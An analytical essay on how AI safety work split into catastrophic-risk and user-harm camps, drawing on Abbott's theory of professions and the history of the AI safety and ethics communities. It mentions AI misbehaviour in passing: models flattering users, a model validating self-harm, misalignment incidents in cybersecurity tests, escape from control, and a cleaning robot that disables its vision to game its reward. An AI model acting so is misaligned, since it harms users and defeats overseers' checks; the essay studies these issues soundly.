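# The split between catastrophic-risk and user-harm work in AI safety: how it formed and what it costs

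## Two kinds of AI safety work and who does them

People who work on AI safety try to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm, and they focus on two kinds of harm. Catastrophic-risk work is research and policy aimed at very large harms from advanced AI, such as loss of human control, mass-casualty weapons or severe cyberattacks. User-harm work is research, policy and daily operations aimed at harm to the people who use an AI product. For example, a chatbot may encourage someone to self-harm, reinforce a delusion, or become a lonely person's only companion. The same companies do both kinds of work, often before the same product launch, but they mostly employ people from different professions for each, and those people accept different kinds of evidence as proof.

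In 2026 a panel of specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the help of Anthropic's large language model Claude Mythos 5.1. Most of them used an earlier snapshot of the model with its safeguards removed. The experts then scored the resulting scenarios from 0 to 4 for uplift, the help the model gave beyond textbooks and a simple web search, and from 0 to 3 for whether the plan would work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, reports that the biologists' median uplift score was 2, which means help that saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated the model about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

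Other weapons tests are run like clinical trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises one that Anthropic ran, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, another group also had Claude without its safeguards, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Such comparisons can show large effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

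Catastrophic-risk work on weapons deals with attacks that nobody has carried out. Its evidence is how much more people can do with the model than without it. The work succeeds if the model stays below a threshold the company has set, or if safeguards are ready when it crosses one. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one when it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known kind of weapon. It reaches the higher one when it could stand in for the few world-class specialists needed to create a new kind. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as past the lower threshold and put access controls and real-time screening around it, but judged that it fell short of the higher one.

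At OpenAI, a small team of specially trained people reviews ChatGPT conversations that software has flagged for signs of serious suicide risk. Since May 2026, adult users have been able to name a friend or relative as a "trusted contact". If the reviewers think the danger may be serious, OpenAI sends that person a short message suggesting that they check in on the user. The message includes none of the chat. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026).

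The reviewers are needed partly because automated detectors raise many false alarms when the messages they look for are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put the share of weekly users whose chats contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent at about 0.15%, and the share of messages with any sign of suicidal thinking at 0.05%. Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 90% of the messages with signs of suicidal thinking and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million messages, it would find 450 of the 500 it should catch, along with almost 10,000 false alarms, and reviewers would have to separate the two.

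In user-harm work, the harm may already be happening, and it falls on the user. The evidence is the conversation, which staff and clinicians judge against a written guide to good and bad replies. Success means a lower rate of bad replies. Clinicians found that an updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than the older GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Across the mental-health topics they rated, the clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time, so expert opinion is no more reliable here than it was among the chemists. The 52% figure also covers only what the model wrote, and it is harder to measure how many people came to less harm.

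Evaluators testing for weapons risks treat the user as a potential attacker and everyone else as potential victims. In a conversation about suicide, the user is the one in danger, and a curt refusal can itself be a failure. The user's intent is also often unclear. For the tests in *Protecting well-being of users*, Anthropic wrote messages from people clearly in crisis, harmless questions, and ambiguous messages, such as a request that might be for fiction. Long conversations are harder to handle than single messages. In simulated long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic found that its new model behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of cases, plus or minus 14 percentage points. With the standing instructions from the company's consumer chatbot, it did so in 94%.

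### The occupations

Alignment researchers try to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Much of their work is detecting when it does something else. OpenAI, for example, tested its model GPT-6 Astra in a simulation built on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Many alignment researchers worry most about a future system that escapes control, but misalignment also includes less catastrophic failures, such as a chatbot that flatters users against their own interests.

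Evaluators of dangerous capabilities, who run the weapons tests described above, measure what a model could help an attacker do or could do on its own. Some work inside AI companies and some in outside groups such as SecureBio, which builds virology tests, and METR, which has tested how far Anthropic's models can automate AI research. Their job exists because AI is "fundamentally a dual-use technology", in the words of Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), meaning that the abilities that help a biologist also help someone trying to poison people.

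Trust and safety staff write and enforce the rules against abuse of a product, a role that AI companies adopted from social media. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, reviewers trained on the company's usage policies could ban a user who was planning to hurt others, and OpenAI might refer an imminent threat to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases, citing privacy.

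Clinicians supply the medical judgement that these staff lack. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care practitioners helped OpenAI with its 2025 changes. They wrote ideal replies, rated the model's actual replies and advised on the general approach.

Designers of model behaviour decide how a model should respond and write this down in documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and in the system prompt, the instructions that a product adds to every conversation. Their work applies to both catastrophic risk and harm to users, and it can be very specific. For example, Anthropic's policy experts noticed that Mythos 5.1 sometimes validated self-harm as a way of coping, even while discouraging it. Before launch, the company added a line to the system prompt to discourage the model from describing self-harm as effective, which partly fixed the problem.

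AI ethics scholars study fairness, accountability and the social effects of AI in use. Their two main venues are the conferences FAccT and AIES, both founded in 2018. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) uses the complete proceedings of both conferences to represent the field.

Human-computer interaction researchers use experiments, interviews, surveys and fieldwork to study how people use computers and are affected by them. Their methods seem well suited to studying user harm, but have an uncertain standing among AI researchers. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Nearly everyone agreed that the field needs more evidence about AI's effects on people, but those with technical backgrounds tended to value human-subjects research less and to collaborate less across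 disciplines. The sample came largely from one conference that aims to unite AI safety and ethics, so the wider population may well be less sympathetic to such work. When technical AI research does involve people, they mostly rate answers or attack the model, and the researchers are studying the model rather than the people.

None of these occupations has an exclusive claim to define and handle the harms a chatbot can cause. The sociologist Andrew Abbott called this kind of claim jurisdiction.

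### Kinds of harm and communities of researchers

"Catastrophic risk versus user harm" distinguishes two kinds of harm. It is easily confused with "AI safety versus AI ethics", which distinguishes two research communities and uses "AI safety" in a narrower sense than the one given at the start. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes a safety community that has historically emphasised technical guarantees and long-term existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or something comparable.

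The split between catastrophic-risk and user-harm work does not match the split between AI safety and AI ethics, because AI ethics scholars have mostly focused on subjects other than harm to chatbot users. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) lists typical subjects for AI ethics: bias and social justice, deepfakes and threats to democracy, intellectual property, privacy, and AI's energy use. Häggström, a mathematician who places his own contributions mostly on the safety side, offers these only as examples, but they do not include dependence on chatbots, which does not belong under existential risk either.

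The Mythos 5.1 system card includes a test called the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a standard set of questions about social stereotypes. One question describes a book club whose organisers are aged 78 and 22, and asks which of them was forgetful. With no further information, the right answer is "unknown". A model that picks the older organiser wrongs a person who is being talked about. Much AI ethics research concerns people in that position, such as job applicants or borrowers scored by software they may never use. A chatbot user, by contrast, chose the product, may enjoy it, and comes to harm over many conversations that nobody else sees. Methods for detecting unequal treatment do not detect this harm, since a chatbot could encourage delusions at the same rate in every demographic group.

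So users' welfare can fall outside both research communities, though it does not always. Bo and colleagues cite catalogues of AI harms that include harms to people using a system, and recent large experiments on emotional reliance and on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree at the expense of truth. But they conclude that the dominant frameworks for AI risk give too little attention to many of the most immediate harms to people.

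"Near-term" and "long-term" are worse labels than either of the other pairs. Häggström wants to abandon them because many leading experts expect the decisive advances in AI within the decade, which is not the long term. Bias and discrimination will also not end soon.

### Are there really two camps?

Some researchers think it does damage to talk about two sides at all. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) begins with the open letter the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, which called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers working on the dangers of AI objected that the letter dwelt on speculative risks and ignored harms the industry was already causing. Such exchanges produced two stereotypes. The "Ethics" person cares about injustice,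 thinks the problem lies in society and considers AI overhyped, while the "Alignment" person cares about extinction, thinks the problem lies in the technology and believes the bold claims made about AI.

Bristow and colleagues give several good arguments that this is a false binary. People disagree about AI along many lines, including whether powerful models should be open to all, whether AI companies hold too much power and whether intelligence is measurable at all. Their answers may correlate with the two stereotypes, but plenty of people hold combinations of views that fit neither. Security professionals, open-source developers and people in poorer countries have concerns of their own. People on both the left and the right believe in uncontrollable AI. The supposed opponents both doubt the companies' commitment to responsibility, want robust regulation and support many of the same policies.

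The labels "safety" and "ethics" are also poor guides, because each can apply to both kinds of work. Concern for future generations is an ethical position, and a biased police algorithm is a safety matter for the person it singles out. Usage also changes over time. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, a founding research director of the British government's AI institute, AISI, recalls a colleague who said, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff." He thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier.

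On this view, the division into two groups itself causes the harm. Political scientists have found that when people's opinions line up into two exclusive groups, each group stereotypes the other more readily and loses the members who could vouch for the other side. If enough people repeat a stereotype, it may then become accurate.

Bristow and colleagues accept that the differences are real, and they describe one as arguably the root of many others. People near the Alignment pole think developers will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while people near the Ethics pole put the chance of that in the foreseeable future at close to zero. The second position has become harder to hold since 2024. In 2026 Anthropic raised its own estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during cybersecurity tests. The other main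 difference is over values, with one side leaning towards protecting the greatest number of people, including those not yet born, and the other towards protecting those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

The false-binary argument is persuasive about what people believe, but much weaker against the claim that people divide the work. Someone can worry equally about engineered viruses and suicidal teenagers and still spend every working day on one of them, among colleagues who do the same. Bristow and colleagues even recommend dividing the work. Their first proposal for easing the dispute is to build institutions in which different teams or departments are responsible for different concerns.

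Published research suggests that the two fields work separately more than they feud. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score more than 3,500 papers from AI safety and AI ethics for how they treat the other field. Only 32 papers set out to discredit it, while 95.4% did not engage with it substantially. This lack of engagement is better evidence that most researchers can do their jobs without reading the other field's work than that they are hostile to it, since a paper on a narrow technical problem may have no reason to mention the other field.

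Catastrophic-risk and user-harm work are split in that they have separate tasks, mostly separate staff, and separate standards of proof. Both kinds can appear in the same document, and the split does not separate good companies from bad ones. The Mythos 5.1 system card reports weapons tests and suicide tests about fifty pages apart. Anthropic compared the weapons results with thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the suicide results with the scores of its earlier models.

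## How occupations claim and divide work

A company that employs both virologists and suicide-prevention specialists has to decide which of them should handle a given failure. Sociologists have studied such decisions for decades in hospitals, law firms and laboratories, and many of them start from Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988). Abbott compared many professions across nineteenth- and twentieth-century England, France and America, whereas most earlier studies had followed one at a time. He treated them as a single system in which groups compete for work, so that when one group takes over an existing task, another has lost it or given it up.

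Abbott, quoted in Carrigan's *Generative AI and the threat to the academic profession*, defines professions as "exclusive occupational groups applying somewhat abstract knowledge to particular cases". This definition doesn't require licences, codes of ethics or professional associations, so it could apply to AI safety.

### The theory, with prescribing as the example

Prescribing medicines used to be doctors' work. *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries* (Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues, 2011) reviews 124 publications on how nurses gained a share of it. By then seven countries, including Britain and the United States, let some nurses prescribe, and the Netherlands and Spain were preparing to.

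Abbott divides professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. *Muscling in and Making Space*, a study of surgical care for older people, quotes him as saying that a profession must be able to "classify a problem, reason about it, and take action on it". In diagnosis, a doctor assigns a patient's complaint to a category that medicine recognises, such as a bacterial chest infection. In treatment, the doctor prescribes an antibiotic. Inference is the reasoning in between, which matters most when the category does not settle the treatment, perhaps because the patient is pregnant or the last drug failed.

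A profession's hold on a task depends heavily on inference, the reasoning that links a diagnosis to a treatment. If a diagnosis always leads to the same treatment, anyone who can follow a rule can do the job, and others will ask why they aren't allowed to. If the link is too loose, outsiders cannot tell whether the experts achieve anything. Carrigan describes this in *Generative AI, the threat of automation and the treatment/diagnosis link* as a dilemma that every profession has to manage. One rule-bound example is the patient group direction in Britain, under which doctors, pharmacists and nurses agree in advance which medicine suits a defined clinical situation. A nurse can then supply it without a doctor, because the team has already done most of the inference.

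An occupation's jurisdiction over a task rests partly on facts about the task and partly on how people have come to see it. Schönfelder and Nilsen (2016) note in *An ideal-typical model for comparing interprofessional relations and skill mix* that Abbott thought people's view of a task was much easier to contest than the facts about it. For example, bacteria respond to an antibiotic the same way whoever chose it, but people can argue about whether choosing it is "medicine" or "nursing".

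Groups use abstract knowledge to win such arguments and to claim entirely new problems. Abbott observed that beauticians can obtain licences and estate agents can write a code of ethics, but neither can redefine someone else's problem as their own. Medicine did so when it redefined alcoholism, obesity and hyperactivity in children as medical problems. Abbott contrasts this with railway dispatchers, who were skilled at moving trains but never generalised their knowledge beyond railways. Their occupation declined with the industry, and their central task now belongs essentially to operations research, a field that other people founded.

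Competition usually begins with a vacancy, which opens when a new technology creates work that nobody has claimed, or when the group that holds a task abandons it or can no longer cope. The group that moves in may drop some of its old work, which creates another vacancy. In prescribing, the possible causes included a shortage of doctors and pressure to cut costs. Chatbots created new work. Before they came into wide use, hardly anyone had the job of deciding how a machine should reply to a suicidal user.

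Claimants then have to win acceptance from the people they work with, the public and the legal system. Nurses who want to prescribe need a change in the law, and Kroezen and colleagues cite the view that getting it takes patients' support and a cohesive nursing community. A change in the law may still have little effect on the ward. Abbott's *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986), a study of lawyers and their competitors, mentions the formal agreements that American lawyers reached with collection agencies in 1937, insurance adjusters in 1939 and accountants in 1944. Lawyers regarded these agreements as a great achievement, but Abbott concluded that they had little to do with what happened at work. His conclusion is a reason to be careful about treating organisation charts and published policies, in any industry, as evidence of how work is divided.

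A contest ends in a settlement. Every group wants full control, but not every group can have it, so most contests end in one of five more limited arrangements. The AI examples below are hypothetical.

| Settlement | Who controls what | In medicine | In an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | One group controls the whole task | Only doctors prescribe | One team alone decides whether a model is safe to release |
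| Subordinate | One group directs and another works under it | A nurse gives the drug that a doctor ordered | Reviewers apply rules that researchers write and can overrule |
| Divided | Each group controls its own part and depends on the other | A doctor diagnoses, then a nurse prescribes in consultation with the doctor | One team tests for weapons risks and another for self-harm, and a release needs both |
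| Intellectual | One group controls the knowledge and lets others practise | A nurse supplies a drug under an expert team's protocol | Alignment researchers define sycophancy and product staff test for it |
| Advisory | One group may interpret or soften another's decisions | A chaplain helps a patient make sense of a diagnosis | Clinicians comment on a model's replies but cannot delay its release |
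| By clientele | Groups do similar work for different clients | Private therapists and public clinics treat the same complaint | One team protects children and another protects business customers |

Nurses reached different settlements with doctors in different countries. Some nurses diagnose and prescribe independently, which Kroezen and colleagues count as full jurisdiction shared by two professions, an arrangement Abbott thought very rare. In most countries doctors remained dominant. Nurses seem to have gained more where the change was meant to improve efficiency. So the settlement depended on the savings health systems wanted as well as on nurses' knowledge. AI companies also have costs they could cut.

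### Purity, dirty work and boundaries

Abbott had earlier argued, in "Status and Status Strain in the Professions" (1981), that members of a profession rank one another by professional purity. The most respected members work on problems from which someone else has already removed the client's messy circumstances. For example, a family doctor sees a frightened man who drinks, has lost his job and has a pain in his side. The surgeon who later treats him deals only with his gallbladder, and has higher status among doctors. The public, however, often admires the professionals who deal with the messy circumstances directly. The strain in Abbott's title arises because professionals gain standing among colleagues by moving away from the work that gives the profession its standing with the public.

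*Work and honor in the law* sets the purity thesis against the view that lawyers esteem service to powerful clients. Corporate lawyers should have high status under either view, since their clients are powerful and often have in-house lawyers who simplify the problem first. The two explanations are also hard to separate in AI safety, because testing a model for help with weapons is both far from the ordinary user and close to the concerns of governments. *Professional Impurities* objects that some kinds of impurity raise a professional's status. Involvement in politics is one of the impurities it examines. Some lawyers have political connections that haven't hurt their status.

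In the 1950s, Everett Hughes, an American sociologist of work, described a similar idea that he called "dirty work". He meant tasks that disgust or degrade the people who do them, or that offend their idea of what their job is for. Every occupation has some, and people with enough authority pass theirs down. Dirty work is often impure work too, but not always. A forensic pathologist handles corpses all day but works on fairly pure problems. For AI companies, the obvious candidate for dirty work is reading conversations about suicide and abuse for hours at a time, which is distressing whether or not it is intellectually demanding.

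Occupations also defend their territory by how they describe themselves. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) studied how scientists persuade the public that they deserve authority and money that other groups do not. One of his cases is John Tyndall, a physicist who gave popular lectures at the Royal Institution in Victorian London and described science differently depending on which rival he faced. He presented science as practical and empirical when competing with the clergy, and he encouraged an experiment, which never took place, to see whether national prayers for the patients of one hospital would lower its death rate. When competing with engineers, who could point to steam engines and telegraphs, he presented science as theoretical and pursued for its own sake.

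Science really is both practical and theoretical, and Tyndall picked whichever true description helped, so Gieryn does not conclude that he was a cynic. People who do boundary work can also be right. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists insisted that only trained experts could judge phrenology, the practice of reading character from bumps on the skull. The anatomists had reputations and university posts to protect, but they were right about phrenology.

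People outside the competing groups can also move the boundaries between them. Faulconbridge, Sarwar and Spring (2023) studied accountants and lawyers at mid-sized English firms that adopted AI between 2018 and 2020 in *How Professionals Adapt to Artificial Intelligence*. They draw on earlier research that distinguishes competition and collaboration between groups from cases where an outsider changes the boundaries, as hospital managers do when they require doctors and nurses to work together. The executives of an AI company can change the boundaries between their safety teams in the same way.

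### Four predictions for AI safety

If people who work on AI safety claim problems the way doctors and lawyers do, each occupation should define a failure as something its own skills can fix. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's delusion. An alignment researcher may see a model that was rewarded in training for winning approval, while a clinician may see a reply that no therapist should give. A trust and safety reviewer may see a gap in the usage policy, and a designer may see a badly chosen personality. All four can be correct, but each definition directs money and authority to different people. Differences in vocabulary alone would be weak evidence, since every specialism has its own words. The prediction fails if the groups share a definition of the failure and a test for it, or if they readily accept definitions that assign the problem to another occupation.

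If the purity thesis is right, work far from users should also carry higher status, which would show up in pay, promotion, authority to stop a release, and which jobs people leave for others. Comparing jobs that deal with the same harm is a better test of this than comparing catastrophic-risk work with user-harm work alone, because people may respect catastrophic-risk work simply because catastrophes are worse. Among people working on self-harm, for example, those who design the model's training should rank above those who read the flagged conversations. If the readers are paid as well and have as much say over a release, and their colleagues regard a move into that job as a promotion, the purity thesis is wrong about AI safety. If status instead depends on which work interests governments, the theory about powerful clients explains it better.

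I expect some problems to have no owner because they fit neither group's definition. To count as an owner, a team needs only a duty to deal with the problem, a budget, and some power over releases.

Emotional reliance is a likely example of a vacancy. It involves no attacker and often breaks no rule, and the user may be happy with the product. The prediction goes further than Abbott, who expected vacancies to attract claimants. A vacancy should last only if the people able to fill it have little to gain. The purity thesis may explain why they would not want this one, since the work is slow and requires dealing with other people's circumstances. A company that gave such a problem an owner and a release-blocking test before any public scandal would count against the prediction. So would a company where a team clearly owned the problem but did the job badly, since that is an ordinary failure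 rather than a vacancy.

Finally, disasters should reopen settlements. A disaster discredits whoever was in charge and moves the argument from the workplace to the newspapers and the courts. Around 2000, large accounting firms were pressing for the right to practise law in partnership with lawyers, and some American state bars were sympathetic. Then Enron's collapse led to the collapse of its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Much of the support disappeared, and Congress restricted what auditors could sell to the companies they audit. The equivalent in AI would be a change in who decides, such as clinicians gaining a veto after a death. The prediction fails if the same teams keep the same powers and only patch the product, or if companies reorganise their safety work just as often in years without a disaster.

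### Where the theory fits badly

No licence or professional body controls entry to AI safety. Doctors can lose the right to practise for serious misconduct. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) points out that AI developers face no comparable threat to their livelihood, and cites research finding that the main computing association's code of ethics had little effect on engineers' daily decisions. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that medicine has a common goal, the patient's health, while market demand sets the AI industry's goals. Some scholars therefore describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a network of people who share beliefs about a problem and about what counts as knowledge of it.

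Abbott's theory can still apply to AI safety work, which has no licence, because he thought abstract knowledge mattered more. But the lack of a licence gives employers more power. A hospital cannot legally assign surgery to unlicensed staff, while an AI company can dissolve a safety team and give its work to anyone. Settlements between AI occupations may therefore be much less stable than those between doctors and nurses, and may reflect the preferences of a few executives.

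The theory is also hard to test. Schönfelder and Nilsen complain that Abbott's concept of jurisdiction lacks measurable parameters, and a review of the book, also titled *The system of professions*, concludes that the theory can show where contests will arise but not who will win them. Almost any office disagreement could be interpreted as a jurisdictional contest. Simple accounts of one profession taking over another's work also deserve suspicion. Abbott (1980), in *Religion, Psychiatry, and Problems of Everyday Life*, used American evidence from 1875 to 1935 to question the common claim that psychiatrists inherited people's everyday problems from the clergy, yet the later review of his book cites psychotherapists and the clergy as an example of such a takeover.

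### Commercial pressure and sincere disagreement

Several explanations can fit the same change, as the history of psychiatry shows. In the late 1960s, American mental health patients received drugs as a last resort, but by 1980 drugs were the first line of treatment (Warner 2009, *Transitions in the Mental Health Field's System of Professions*). Among historians of psychiatry, Edward Shorter credits scientific evidence, while David Healy thinks market forces explain much of the shift. Warner, who studied one American city, emphasises a change in what mental health professionals claimed to be experts in. They stopped trying to treat the "total person", and the ranking of their professions changed as a result.

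The commercial explanation for the split in AI safety is that companies pay for whatever protects sales, reassures regulators or prevents lawsuits, and that occupations organize around that funding. Flattery may keep people using a chatbot, for example, so a company has a reason to leave it alone that is unrelated to professional status. This explanation is partly compatible with Abbott's, which allows for outside forces, but becomes a rival if money explains the pattern without reference to the occupations. The two can be tested where their predictions differ. If universities and charities, which sell no chatbots, neglect the same problems as companies do, commercial pressure on products cannot fully explain the neglect. The occupational explanation looks weak if a company quickly assigns senior people to a messy, low-status problem once it starts to cost money.

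The other rival explanation is that people simply disagree. Someone who sees a 10% chance that AI will kill all eight billion people expects 800 million deaths, while someone who puts the chance at one in a million expects 8,000. Two people with such different estimates could sensibly choose different careers even if both cared only about saving lives, and no theory of professions is needed to explain why they rarely meet. Differences in values would widen the gap.

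One could test this explanation against Abbott's by comparing people who give similar probabilities and hold similar values but trained in different fields. If their training still predicts which harms they work on, occupation matters. If people change jobs when their estimates change, whatever their training, sincere disagreement explains more of the split. Asking them about their motives would be less informative, because a person can honestly believe in a definition of a problem that suits their career, as Tyndall apparently did.

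## How two research communities formed

In 2000 hardly anyone had a job preventing harm from AI. Over the next two decades two research communities created such jobs, and each needed a problem, funders, places to publish and recruits. The community now called AI safety began with a prediction about machines that did not yet exist, while AI ethics, as the other is now called, started from software that was already making decisions about people.

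### Institutes, donors and forums

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer with no university post, founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. Three years later the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published a thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. A capable enough machine would use every resource it could reach, including the ones people need to live. It would do this without any hostility toward people, because its designers gave it the wrong goal. The research problem was therefore how to give a machine the right goal before it becomes too capable to correct, which is the most ambitious version of alignment.

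Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide audience, and in 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a research centre on the subject at Berkeley. Most academics stayed out of the field. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently they dismissed it as "very fringe".

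American federal agencies had little interest in alignment research, so most of the money came from donors close to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the causes where a donation or a career does the most good. The movement first concentrated on causes such as malaria nets and deworming. Some members then argued that the future may hold far more people than are alive today, so even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could matter more than saving many lives now. Coefficient Giving, a funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has spent more than $205 million on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024.

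Effective altruists also built a careers service, 80,000 Hours, which ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are. Looking for neglected problems is much like looking for what Abbott called vacancies. Shazeda Ahmed, who researches technology and society, said on *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that the service's early case for AI safety was that everybody was working on ethics and nobody on existential risk. She thinks the money that followed has made that argument obsolete.

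*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton, is the fullest outside account of this community. They started in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, and looked at who was doing AI safety work. According to a talk abstract from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, they analysed four sites: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

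The recruits Ahmed describes had mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from physics and philosophy. Ahmed does not list psychiatry or clinical psychology. Newcomers read the same blogs and the same few books, including *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. They could then join training programmes such as MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Transformer reports that applications to MATS have grown about twentyfold in three years.

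Many catastrophic-risk researchers published on two websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, before or instead of submitting to a journal. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher must earn the trust of existing members; working in alignment isn't enough. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual machine-learning venues, they said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write papers for them, and were too busy. Someone who expects human-level AI within two years also has little reason to wait three months for reviewers.

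The Future Fund put a 15% chance on humanity going extinct or losing most of its potential through loss of control of AI, if human-level AI arrived by 2070. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, it offered $500,000 to anyone whose analysis moved that figure down to 7% or up to 35%. The fund asked entrants to post their work, or a link to it, on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the Effective Altruism Forum, though it also accepted work published elsewhere. According to the EA Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize*, the judges also included a panel of "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund, went bankrupt in November 2022, and the fund dissolved.

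The fund would have paid a sceptic as much as a pessimist, which counts against the idea that donors only wanted to hear their own views. But the sceptic had to argue in terms of probabilities, and the fund suggested websites where most readers already took the risk seriously. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that close networks and shared jargon gave the community its influence. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they also noted a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a danger that everyone would end up thinking alike.

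Starting from one donor's grants probably made the field look more tightly knit than it was, because donors tend to fund people they know. Still, Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes the same closeness, including housemates and romantic partners.

### Fairness workshops and audits

In December 2014, Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas organised a one-day workshop in Montreal at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference. NIPS's announcement, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, described growing anxiety about machine learning's role in decisions about employment, health care, education and policing, and cited a White House review of big data from the same year. Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist who had left an industry job in 2011 to study these questions, wrote in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014) that she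 was excited the workshop had happened at all.

The workshop grew into a conference called FAT*, now FAccT. The first one, at New York University's law school in February 2018, was expected to draw more than 450 people (ACM FAccT, 2018). Benthall explains in *Critical reflections on FAT* 2018* that the asterisk was a wildcard, signalling a wider range than the earlier workshops on machine learning. AIES also began in 2018. By 2020 FAT* had separate tracks for law and for the social sciences and humanities, according to *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* (2020).

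These conferences gave newcomers to AI ethics a route into academic careers that AI safety lacked. A doctoral student could publish a peer-reviewed paper at FAccT and use it to get a university post. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) found that AI safety had workshops at other conferences but none of its own. The field still had no independent conference when Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected papers in 2025, so they had to gather much of the safety research from the websites of laboratories and individuals.

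Universities paid many of the ethics researchers, but technology companies employed others and helped sponsor FAccT. This made some members uneasy. For *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), Laufer, Jain and colleagues emailed 918 people connected with the conference and got 60 replies, some of which complained about its ties to industry. There were too few replies to show how common this worry was.

The field modeled its evidence on audits. An auditor gives a system cases that differ in one respect, such as the race a name suggests, and compares the results. For a 2013 study, Latanya Sweeney searched online for more than 2,000 names and found that names given mostly to Black babies were 25% more likely to bring up an advertisement suggesting an arrest record. dblp's *FAT 2018* lists her as the conference's first keynote speaker. At the same conference, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented *Gender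 Shades*, a test of three companies' software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. The highest error rates were 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

An audit can also show that people disagree about what fairness is. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black people as higher risk, compared with 23% of white people. The company that sold COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

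Both could be right. Mathematicians proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect test can keep its flags equally reliable across groups and also equalise every error rate. Suppose 50 of the 100 people in one group would reoffend, and 20 of the 100 in another. A test flags 50 people in the first group, 30 of them correctly, and 20 in the second, 12 of them correctly. Its flags are 60% reliable in both groups. But it has wrongly flagged 20 of the 50 people in the first group who would not reoffend, or 40%, and only 8 of the 80 in the second, or 10%.

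Such puzzles attracted computer scientists. Laufer and colleagues found that fairness and machine learning dominated FAccT papers from 2018 to 2021, crowding out policy and governance.

An audit such as *Gender Shades* documents a harm that is already happening to an identifiable group, and outsiders can repeat the measurement. Researchers trained to expect that kind of evidence will find the paperclip machine thought experiment unconvincing. Others are trained to multiply the chance of a disaster by the number of lives at stake, and they may accept every figure in the audit and still decide to work on something else.

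### Drawing the boundary

In 2016 six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley turned alignment into something that ordinary machine-learning researchers could work on. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, cases where a designer has a certain task in mind but the system "produced harmful and unexpected results". They illustrated five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot:

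- It knocks over a vase because going around it would take longer (negative side effects).
- It switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking).
- It cannot ask about every object before throwing it away (scalable oversight).
- It experiments by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration).
- It uses habits learned in an office on a factory floor (distributional shift).

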